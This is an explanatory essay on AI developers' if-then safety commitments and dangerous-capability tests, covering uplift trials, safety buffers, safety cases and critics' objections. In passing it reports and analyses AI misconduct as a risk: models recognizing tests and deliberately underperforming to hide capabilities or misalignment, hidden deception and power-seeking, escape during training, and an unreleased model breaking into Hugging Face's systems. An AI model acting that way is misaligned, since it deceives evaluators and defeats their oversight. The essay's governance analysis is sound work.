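# The defense of if-then AI commitments as early-warning tripwires

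## Dangerous-capability tests and the commitments built on them

An if-then commitment is a promise that an AI developer makes about a danger its models do not yet pose. If a model gains a stated capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will hold the model back until stated safeguards are in place. The capability serves as a tripwire, and the developer can use lighter precautions until a model reaches it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and other developers followed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for later AI rules in California, New York and the European Union.

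The whole arrangement depends on somebody being able to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Shevlane (2023) explained the idea to a general audience in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, on behalf of a group of researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The group wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as mounting a cyberattack, deceiving people skillfully or helping design a weapon. It also wanted them to test how prone a model is to use such skills for harm, which Shevlane calls the model's alignment.

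A model may be capable of causing harm without being inclined to. It may know how to culture a pathogen but refuse to discuss it, and a user who gets around the refusal can get expert help. Testers therefore often examine a version of the model that has not yet learned to refuse. Inclination is also much harder to test than capability. One successful run is enough to show that a model can do a task, whereas Shevlane wants alignment tests to confirm good behavior across a very wide range of scenarios and, where possible, to examine the model's internal workings. Most published commitments are based on capability.

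Biology offers a good example of how a capability test works. The question the test tries to answer comes from a threshold the developer has written down. METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that proposed policies of this type in 2023, collects such thresholds, including OpenAI's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is "counterfactual" only to the extent that it lets novices do more than they could have done with the tools of 2021.

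Nobody can run that experiment, since it would mean asking volunteers to make a weapon, so testers use indirect measures. Some work with biologists to write questions about the difficult steps, then compare the model's answers with those of experts. METR notes that Anthropic also measured how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, how it scored on a public benchmark of biology tasks, and how much it helped novices in what developers call an uplift trial.

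An uplift trial comes closest to the wording of the threshold. Suppose testers recruit forty people who have science degrees and no experience with weapons, and ask each of them for a detailed plan to obtain and grow a particular pathogen. Twenty work with the internet alone. The other twenty also have the model. Specialists then mark every plan against a list of steps that a real attempt would have to get right, without knowing which group it came from. If the internet group averages 20 percent and the model group 50 percent, the model has multiplied the score by 2.5. (These are made-up figures, chosen to show the arithmetic.)

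Someone at the company must still judge whether 2.5 amounts to "meaningful" assistance, and whether a better plan on paper would lead to a better result in the laboratory, where much of the work depends on hands-on skill. Few companies commit to a number beforehand. METR singles out xAI and the coding-model company Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, and most of the other policies describe their thresholds in prose.

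High scores also prove more than low ones. If the model group does far better, the model can help. A low score shows that the model lacks the skill only if the testers tried hard enough to draw it out. Drawing out a skill, which researchers call elicitation, can be as simple as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. Even careful developers miss some of this. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked those two techniques, though it thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

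Developers try to allow for such errors with a safety buffer, triggering the response when a capability is near but not yet clearly present. Under Anthropic's first policy, the alarm was to go off while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of the danger. A year later the company conceded, in the same log entry, that its techniques could not confidently predict how close a model was to that point, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It argued that this mattered little as long as capabilities rose smoothly, but nobody has measured the size of the buffer precisely.

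### The parts of a commitment, and who has made one

An if-then commitment has four parts: a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguards it requires, and a default response if those safeguards are missing.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the first parts fit together. One of its thresholds is a model that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic pairs this threshold with a set of safeguards it calls ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. Classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, block dangerous exchanges. Trusted users can apply for exemptions, and outsiders earn bounties for finding ways past the classifiers. Other controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained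 model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

A policy with thresholds is much weaker without a default response, because a developer that reached a threshold with no safeguards ready could carry on without breaking its word. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. OpenAI ties the response to severity. A model at its "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

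In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety frameworks, the general name for these policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; last revised March 2026) also gives twelve. Twenty companies have promised to write a framework, sixteen at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four later. METR's index of the published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not produced one by the end of 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

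METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. All nine companies with thresholds also stated conditions under which they would halt a model's release or development. On that evidence, nine of the frameworks contain both the "if" and the "then" of an if-then commitment.

Several of the texts have changed since. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July 8. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. METR's count of halting conditions is based on the older version 2.2.

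OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been at version 2 since April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, and called the older framework the foundation of its approach. By August OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was doing so because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 in METR's December list.

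More complete safety frameworks do not always contain firmer commitments. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with updated and more complete frameworks, but complained that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who makes the decision.

The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, describe how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and comply with the framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This last requirement applies the tripwire idea in regulation, since a tier can't provide early warning if every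 model has already passed it.

### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

Engineers in nuclear power, rail and offshore oil have long had to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular setting. An AI model might be acceptable inside a locked-down research environment but not as a public product, so a safety case for one setting does not carry over to the other.

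A developer can argue in two different ways that an AI model is acceptable. One is an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. If a model cannot explain how to grow a pathogen, it makes little difference whether its filters fail or someone steals its weights. Dangerous-capability tests provide direct evidence for this argument, though they may fail to elicit a capability the model has.

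In a positive safety argument, the developer admits that the model can do the harmful thing but claims that it is safe enough to build or use anyway. The evidence then has to address whether the filters withstand determined attackers, whether the weights are secure against the people likely to want them, and whether the model has any tendency to cause harm unprompted. This evidence becomes less reliable as attackers learn, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can make no guarantees when facing "continually adaptive attackers".

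In practice the two arguments often appear in the same document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misaligned models in numbered claims. The first is an inability argument that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims are positive arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believes. The second possibility could weaken both arguments, since a model that knows it is being tested can hide capabilities as well as misalignment.

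The company expects the balance between the two to shift. Its policy allows a case about sabotage by AI systems to be fairly simple at first and to "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably have to add monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence about the model's propensities. Signs of this shift have already appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked.

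In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in preparation. Within weeks, on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level, the first model the company had put there. Once a company has made that announcement, no capability test can support a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so any case for its safety must rest on a positive argument.

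### The objection

Critics argue that when a model fails a dangerous-capability test, the developer learns that the model is weak but nothing about how to make a strong model safe. A rule built on the test therefore seems to fail when it is needed, because it can forbid business as usual once a model passes the threshold but has no safety standard to enforce after that.

In an early proposal from 2023, Shevlane said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it had the wrong goals. To deploy such a model, a developer would have to demonstrate "an unusually high standard of safety". Shevlane does not describe that standard, and the capability tests could not have defined it.

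Three years later, campaigners for regulation made much the same complaint in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules. They compare AI with nuclear facilities, where each category of hazard has its own required safeguards. They write that AI has "no agreed set of safeguards to match each level of risk", and argue that without one, regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them.

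Before these tests existed, some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, had raised the problem as an objection to AI governance. They said that even a government with all the legal power it wanted might be unable to require safe AI while nobody could say what a safe system would look like.

Defenders of if-then commitments, including Holden Karnofsky in papers from 2024, reply that the tests were meant only to warn that stronger safeguards are due. This leaves open whether a warning is enough without a way to certify that a capable model is safe. Anthropic also says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the safeguards future models will need, which raises the question of whether a warning works when nobody has defined the response.

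## The defense: the tests are meant to warn, not to certify

Defenders of if-then commitments concede that a dangerous-capability evaluation cannot show that a capable model is safe. They intend it only as a warning, and say that showing that safeguards work requires separate methods. For misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes capability tests to establish whether a model needs safeguards, and red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, to establish whether they are good enough.

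A skeptic may suspect that defenders thought of this division only after the tests had disappointed them. The early documents suggest otherwise.

### Warning as the original purpose

METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023, the same month Anthropic released its first policy. Under the proposal, a developer should state what level of capability it can handle with its current protective measures, and at what point it would have to stop until those measures improved. METR says a good policy has five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

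One of METR's two main examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. That capability is the limit. The protections are usage restrictions that stop anyone from getting such help, and security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. Evaluation means a procedure for catching early warning signs promptly. The response is to pause if the developer cannot improve its protections quickly. Accountability means that outsiders can check all this and that the developer does not change the policy hastily or in secret.

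METR said that a developer that could not stop users from getting help with weapons would have to keep the model from everyone, including its own staff. If the developer could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. In this scheme, the capability tests serve only to detect the danger in time. METR treated the adequacy of the protections as a separate question that researchers were still working on.

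OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes an experiment that might serve as a "tripwire", a sign that a model calls for caution and further testing.

OpenAI recruited 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The biosecurity specialists who wrote the tasks based each one on a different agent so that nobody would leave with complete instructions. Expert graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

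With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although according to a footnote, the accuracy result would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. With groups this small, the study could detect only very large effects. The biologists and students are also hard to compare because only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that never refused, and some students spent a good part of their time trying to get around refusals.

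OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift" and admitted that nobody knew how large an effect would be dangerous, so it was unclear whether the tripwire had gone off. It also noted that standard significance tests are poorly suited to this purpose. They are designed to limit false positives, in which a researcher reports an effect that isn't there. With a tripwire, a false negative may do far more harm, because the developer carries on without safeguards it needs.

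The study could not certify that GPT-4 was safe, because it was not designed to measure how well the model's refusals hold up against a determined attacker. It provided about half of what a warning system needs. OpenAI had a measurement it could repeat on later models, but no agreed score at which to act.

### Why an easy test can support a strong conclusion

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Holden Karnofsky wrote it as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He discloses that he had worked with METR on the original idea, is married to Anthropic's president, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. GovAI says he led the development of Anthropic's 2026 policy. By then he had changed his mind about how tightly a company should bind itself.

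His example of a tripwire is more exact than most company thresholds. It describes a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Since nobody can test this directly, Karnofsky describes substitutes that get cheaper as they become less realistic. Testers can have volunteers carry out laboratory work as difficult as the hardest steps, but with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI model and advise novices over a chat program. This shows which steps people get stuck on, and testers can use the transcripts to write questions for a quick automated test. The cheapest test is to ask the model questions about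 chemistry and biology, and most testing in 2024 was of this sort.

Such questions measure danger poorly, but they are useful because they are much easier than the real task. A model that can coach a novice through months of laboratory work must be able to answer an expert's questions about that work, so if a model does badly on the questions, testers can conclude that it can't do the coaching. This is the inability argument from the previous section. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a full version, which names several capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model has crossed none of them. It cautions that such a case may not be sufficient even for near-term systems.

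The inference holds only if the easy task is a prerequisite for the hard one and the testers have elicited the model's best performance. If a model recognized the test and deliberately did badly, the inference would be invalid.

A good score doesn't support an equally strong conclusion. The model may have memorized similar questions from its training data, or it may know the theory but be unable to help a novice whose cell culture keeps dying for reasons the novice can't describe. After a good score, the developer can no longer be sure that the model is too weak to matter, but the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

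Developers then need harder tests. A second Carnegie paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), proposes that every tripwire come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, however expensive. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe laboratory project as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the tripwire capability, because a supervised experiment differs from an actual plot, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the capability is present and put the safeguards in place.

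Under this rule, doubt favors carrying on while the model still fails easy tests, and favors precaution once it has passed the hardest one. Karnofsky predicted in December 2024 that there would be an awkward period in between, when models had improved enough that the easy tests were no longer reassuring but did not clearly show danger either. That has since happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model to be over a threshold. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high either.

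### What a silent test and a triggered test are worth

An invented example makes the asymmetry easier to see. Suppose that one model in ten has a certain dangerous capability. An easy test triggers, meaning that the model scores above the alarm level, for 95 percent of the models that have the capability and for 30 percent of those that lack it. If testers ran it on 1,000 models, they could expect these results:

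| | Test triggers | Test stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Model lacks the capability | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

Of the 635 models that trigger no warning, 5 have the capability. So when a model triggers no warning on this cheap set of questions, the chance that it has the capability falls from 10 percent to 0.8 percent.

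Of the 365 models that trigger the test, 95 (26 percent) have the capability. A developer whose model triggers the test has more reason to worry than before, but the odds are still almost three to one that the model lacks the capability. Announcing that the model is dangerous would be a mistake, and so would ignoring the result.

A harder test can then screen out most of the false alarms. Suppose it also catches 95 percent of the capable models but gives a false alarm for only 5 percent of the others. Among the 365 models, it would trigger for about 90 that have the capability and 14 that don't, so a model that triggered both tests would have about an 87 percent chance of having the capability. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic, because testers who failed to draw out a skill the first time may well fail the second time for the same reason.

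The example also shows how an easy test becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose ordinary models get so good at biology that 95 percent of the harmless ones trigger the test, the same rate as the dangerous ones. A model that triggers it then has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. Not triggering the test also becomes less reassuring as dangerous capabilities become common. If half of all models had the capability, a model that didn't trigger the original test would still have a nearly 7 percent chance of having it.

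These percentages don't show whether a capable model is safe. Among the 95 capable models that trigger the test, one might run behind well-tested filters on a secure server and another might have weights that anyone can download, yet both get the same score. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that developers still measure capability because it is easier to evaluate than risk. The test can help place a model above or below a threshold, but, as the defenders say, evidence that the safeguards are adequate has to come from elsewhere.

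False alarms are a problem too. In the table, the developer gets 270 of them and 95 genuine warnings, or just under three false alarms per warning. METR raised this problem in 2023, when it was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably caught early signs without constant false alarms. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for very large harms, such as a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. Against a loss of that size, three false alarms per warning look acceptable if each one means adding a filter the model didn't need, but much less so if each one means halting development for a year.

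### Triggering early

Even a correct warning comes too late if the model is already dangerous and the safeguards are a year away. The safety buffer is meant to leave enough time to put the safeguards in place before the model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic's first policy, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, put numbers on this idea. The company planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. That interval was smaller than its sixfold buffer. Suppose a model trained with 100 units of compute just fails to trigger the test. The next test is due at 400 units. If the buffer is right, the danger begins no earlier than about 600, so the developer will catch the model in time and have some room while the tests run. The aim is to catch a model when it barely triggers the test and is still short of the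 real danger, then hold it back until the matching safeguards are ready. Google DeepMind also promised early-warning tests with an adequate buffer, but gave no such figures.

The arithmetic is sound, but the sixfold estimate behind it was shaky, as Anthropic later conceded. The buffer also has to cover improvements made after the test, because people keep finding better prompts, tools and further training methods that get more out of an existing model. A developer can retest its own model, but it can't recall stolen copies or ones it has released to the public.

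A larger buffer also causes more false alarms. But some of the 270 harmless models in the table might be close to having the capability, and the buffer is meant to catch those. A developer who wants early warning can't treat every early trigger as a mistake.

### Agreeing on the condition without agreeing on the date

The defense is partly political. In 2023, people who wanted to halt AI development and people who thought it far too early to worry had little to negotiate about. METR offered both sides a conditional promise: if dangerous capabilities appear, development stops until the protections are good enough; otherwise it continues. Someone who expects those capabilities next year will expect strong safeguards next year, while someone who expects them in fifty years, or never, is agreeing to little more than some testing.

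This was a large compromise for Karnofsky. In his 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built very advanced systems soon and on the current course. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate worldwide pause, backed by regulation. But many people thought such risks were far-fetched or manageable, or cared more about keeping the United States ahead of its rivals. He thought all of them could support a conditional pause. He added that someone who accepts one condition for a pause can still think other conditions would justify one.

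This argument gives people good reason to sign the commitment, but less reason to expect agreement when the time comes to act on it. People agree to act if a model has the capability, but the test gives only a probability that it does. At the 26 percent in the example, a worried person will focus on the one-in-four chance that the model can help terrorists, and a skeptic on the likelihood that it can't. They then have the argument they had hoped to postpone. Anthropic had much the same difficulty. It expected its thresholds to build consensus about the risks, but they were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. It introduced safeguards as a precaution, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

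### Targets, schedules and a trial run for regulation

Some of the claimed benefits do not depend on a clear result. A commitment gives test designers a target. A team that might otherwise measure whatever is easy to measure about a model's knowledge of biology has to ask whether the model is close to a particular tripwire. The team can also judge a cheap test by how well its result predicts the result of an expensive one. Limit evals provide a target too. Designers can build any test that they can show a model must be able to pass in order to pass the hardest one, and a bad score is then evidence that the model lacks the capability.

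A commitment also gives a company a schedule for building safeguards. If it expects a model to reach the tripwire in two years, it can work backward to decide when to hire security engineers and when its filters must be ready. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. The hope was that companies would compete on safeguards as well as products, because nobody could sell a powerful model without safeguards.

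There is some evidence that this worked. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It also says that some other companies have since built similar classifiers. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and nobody can observe what it would have built without one. Still, the company named the safeguards as a requirement beforehand and then put them in place, which supports its claim better than a statement of good intentions would.

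The longer-term aim was regulation. METR saw voluntary policies as practice for rules that would bind everyone, since companies could try out tests and procedures much faster than a legislature could. It expected outsiders to demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves. In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which more institutions would publish commitments over the next year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and governments might be able to base rules on proven practices after about two years.

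He was nearly right about the timing, as the rules in California, New York and the European Union show, but their content is less substantial than he had hoped. So far, the trial run has mostly produced a legal duty to publish a policy, without an agreed list of what the policy must require.

### What Karnofsky concedes

Karnofsky writes that it will "probably never be possible to fully rule out" that a model has a tripwire capability. Testers may miss something the model can already do, and techniques developed years later may get more out of it. The 5 capable models that the test misses in the invented example illustrate this doubt. He accepts that people who think the risks are huge and imminent will probably not find the framework cautious enough. Others will object that nobody can weigh a technology's costs and benefits in advance, and he grants that this is hard.

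He also says the approach works best when prevention is possible and matters a great deal, as with a single catastrophic attack. For harms that build up through many smaller incidents, he thinks it may be better to monitor and respond. The most important risks may turn out to be ones nobody has written a tripwire for. His partial answer is that some safeguards, such as strong protection of model weights, would help against many dangers, including some nobody has thought of yet.

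He thinks voluntary promises will not hold back companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. If only careful developers keep their promises, the careless ones may pull ahead. METR's original proposal allowed for this with an escape clause. A developer could continue past its limits if the risk from its competitors was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to reduce that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky endorsed such clauses as a stopgap, and said that regulation and probably international coordination would be needed in the long run.

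The commitments were also vague, and critics objected to this from the start. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, replies that the commitments should be judged as first drafts. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor core. Nobody can do that for AI systems that do not exist yet, and other industries took decades to develop mature methods. He argues that companies that waited for equally rigorous commitments would most likely have none in the meantime. He would rather they publish rough commitments and revise them often, as they do with their products.

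That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a finished policy on the first day, but it makes the defense depend on how the revisions turn out. Karnofsky suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the open questions they list. By that measure, a gap that remains after several versions counts against the framework.

### What the defense assumes about the response

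All of this justifies a test that only warns of danger, provided that the warning leads to useful action. Karnofsky's example commitment specifies what that action must achieve. A company may deploy a model with the tripwire capability only if a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and may keep the weights at all only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

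Defining safeguards by their result lets the company make the promise years before anyone knows which filters or security measures will work. But someone must eventually judge whether the promised result has been achieved, and the reasoning behind the capability tests doesn't apply to that judgment. A capability test can err on the side of caution by being easier than the real task. Red teaming would have the same margin only if the testers were better than the attackers they stand in for. When they fail to break a safeguard, the company learns only that these people failed in the time they had.

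The defense also assumes that a company knows what response to prepare. Google DeepMind's first framework named its dangerous capability levels but, as Karnofsky pointed out, did not specify which safeguards each level required. The company would decide case by case, and said it intended to match safeguards to levels later. After a warning under that policy, the company would still have had to choose its safeguards before it could prepare them.

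This difficulty comes partly from how tripwires are chosen. One of Karnofsky's criteria is that the safeguards be hard to achieve, since a company can adopt easy ones right away. If-then commitments therefore apply mainly where the safeguards are expensive, slow to put in place or not yet invented. Developers at least know what kind of safeguards they need for biological weapons. For AI that can automate AI research, Karnofsky says it might be important to have a plan for preventing and detecting power-seeking by models, ideally one that most alignment researchers would accept. He adds that it is not clear how or when anyone will be able to do this reliably.

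## The critics' case: an alarm is only as good as the planned response

Critics attacked this weakness within weeks of the first policy. In October 2023, as the British government prepared to host its AI Safety Summit, several people who feared an AI catastrophe at least as much as METR did wrote that the whole approach was mistaken. Two supporters defended it the same month. Paul Christiano, who had been refining the idea and arguing for it, wrote *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Evan Hubinger wrote *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), in which he disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Both mostly answered objections already in circulation, so some of the critics' arguments never got a direct reply.

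### What happens after the alarm

In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called the tests themselves harmless at worst and sometimes useful, but he wanted to know what people would do when one triggered. The leading companies might announce that they cannot safely go any further while small research groups are close behind. A company that keeps its promise would then stop its own work, and somebody else would build the dangerous system a little later. Soares thought governments needed a plan for this case before it arose, along with limits on computing power and a system for monitoring chips.

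The invented example of 1,000 models shows how much depends on the response. The easy test caught 95 of the 100 dangerous models. If a warning leads to adequate safeguards only one time in five, 19 of those 95 models get them. A better test that caught 99 would raise this to about 20. Keeping the easy test but doubling the chance of an adequate response would raise it to 38.

Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI made the complaint more bluntly in *Taking control*, a set of proposals aimed at the same summit: "The safeguards do not exist" (Miotti, 2023). Miotti was right about that. Anthropic had admitted that it did not know what safeguards its ASL-4 models would need, and Miotti thought no other company was further along. Miotti also claimed that the policies did not require a company to say whether it would pause. This was wrong about Anthropic, which had promised to pause.

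Responding also takes time, and the tests may not give enough warning. MIRI researchers Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that nobody can tell when testers have drawn out everything a model can do, so no test can set an upper limit on its abilities. On one public test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

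Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a safety buffer can fail. The skill that serves as a warning and the dangerous skill may be closer together than testers expect, so that a model acquires both between one round of tests and the next. Or a common cause may produce both at once, leaving no warning period. They conclude that tests can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but that waiting until then may be dangerous. If a model pursues goals of its own, an alarm after training could come too late, because the model might escape control during training or internal use.

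Christiano was more confident about detection. He thought the chance that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe was well over 90 percent, though he gave no calculation. He agreed with the critics about the importance of the response. In a comment under his post, evidently his own, he wrote that almost all of the risk came from people failing to manage dangers after they had appeared.

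Hubinger's proposed response is for developers to stop scaling (training ever more powerful models) when a capability test triggers, and to resume only when they can meet a safety target. Nobody knew how to write such a target for models that might be able to take control from humans, so Hubinger wanted policies to leave "an explicitly empty hole" for it. Researchers could fill the hole if they later learned to read a model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden deception. Until then, the company would stay blocked and would have good reason to move people from scaling to that research.

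This does answer the complaint that no response exists, because a company always knows how to stop, even if it doesn't know which safeguards will work. But it has to follow through when it has the most to lose by stopping. Barnett and Thiergart expected companies to come under pressure to find quick, incomplete fixes, or to argue that the science of testing was too young to justify a halt. Some companies have not even promised to halt. Amazon's framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), rules out deploying a model without adequate safeguards but does not commit the company to pausing development.

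A halt at one company doesn't stop the competitors close behind it, which is the problem Soares raised. Hubinger expected governments to deal with them, since he thought governments were good at bringing a reckless minority into line once most of an industry had accepted a standard. Christiano also relied on regulation and eventually international coordination. Both granted that a company's alarm needs a response from governments as well as from the company, though neither claimed that such a response was ready.

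### Who has to prove what

Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI wrote *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) after spending several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, chiefly nuclear power. The essay describes the usual steps in risk management. An organization first decides how much risk it will tolerate, in both likelihood and severity. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes the project until every risk falls within the limit. After that, it monitors the risks and reports them to the people who bear them. Campos accepted capability tests as a way to monitor risk, but objected that AI companies were using them without first setting a limit.

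One of METR's example thresholds is crossed when a model lets most people with a life sciences degree do about as well at developing a biological weapon as people with specialist doctorates do without AI. Campos asks why it should be most people. Would it be acceptable if only one graduate in ten could do it? Nobody can say without first deciding what chance of how many deaths is too high. He also objects to the word "unlikely" in Anthropic's first policy, because it could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to have an expected core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years.

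Campos's number for AI is much weaker than the nuclear one. He says that forecasters and safety researchers he asked put the yearly chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, and as high as 5 percent. He doesn't say how many people he asked or how they reached their estimates. The record since Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 hardly tests the figure, because a year and a half without a disaster would be likely even if 5 percent were right.

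Miotti stated the legal side of the objection. Under these policies, AI development counts as safe until an auditor shows that it is dangerous, which "reverse[s] the standard burden of proof in high-risk sectors". Miotti exaggerated in adding that developers could continue until auditors had clear evidence of danger, because safety buffers were already meant to trigger the response earlier. But as long as a model hasn't shown dangerous capabilities in the tests, the developer may continue, and anyone who thinks the tests have missed something has to prove it.

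The critics' alternative is affirmative safety, which Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, worked out in the most detail. A regulator begins by listing the categories of large-scale risk and setting a tolerable probability for each. As illustrations, they suggest 1 in 100,000 for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for loss of human control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. (They give no period of time, which a real limit would need.)

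The developer then has to show the regulator that its work stays below every limit. Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence from the model's behavior, internal workings and training. The developer would also have to show that it can protect the weights, that its staff take safety seriously and that it can respond quickly in an emergency. It may build or deploy the system only after the regulator finds the case adequate.

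Miotti would base this duty on how much computing power a training run uses, so that nobody has to find a dangerous capability first. Most AI projects would fall below the lower of two limits and need no permission. Between the limits, a developer would need a regulator's approval. Above the upper limit, initially 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, only a single international institution could train models.

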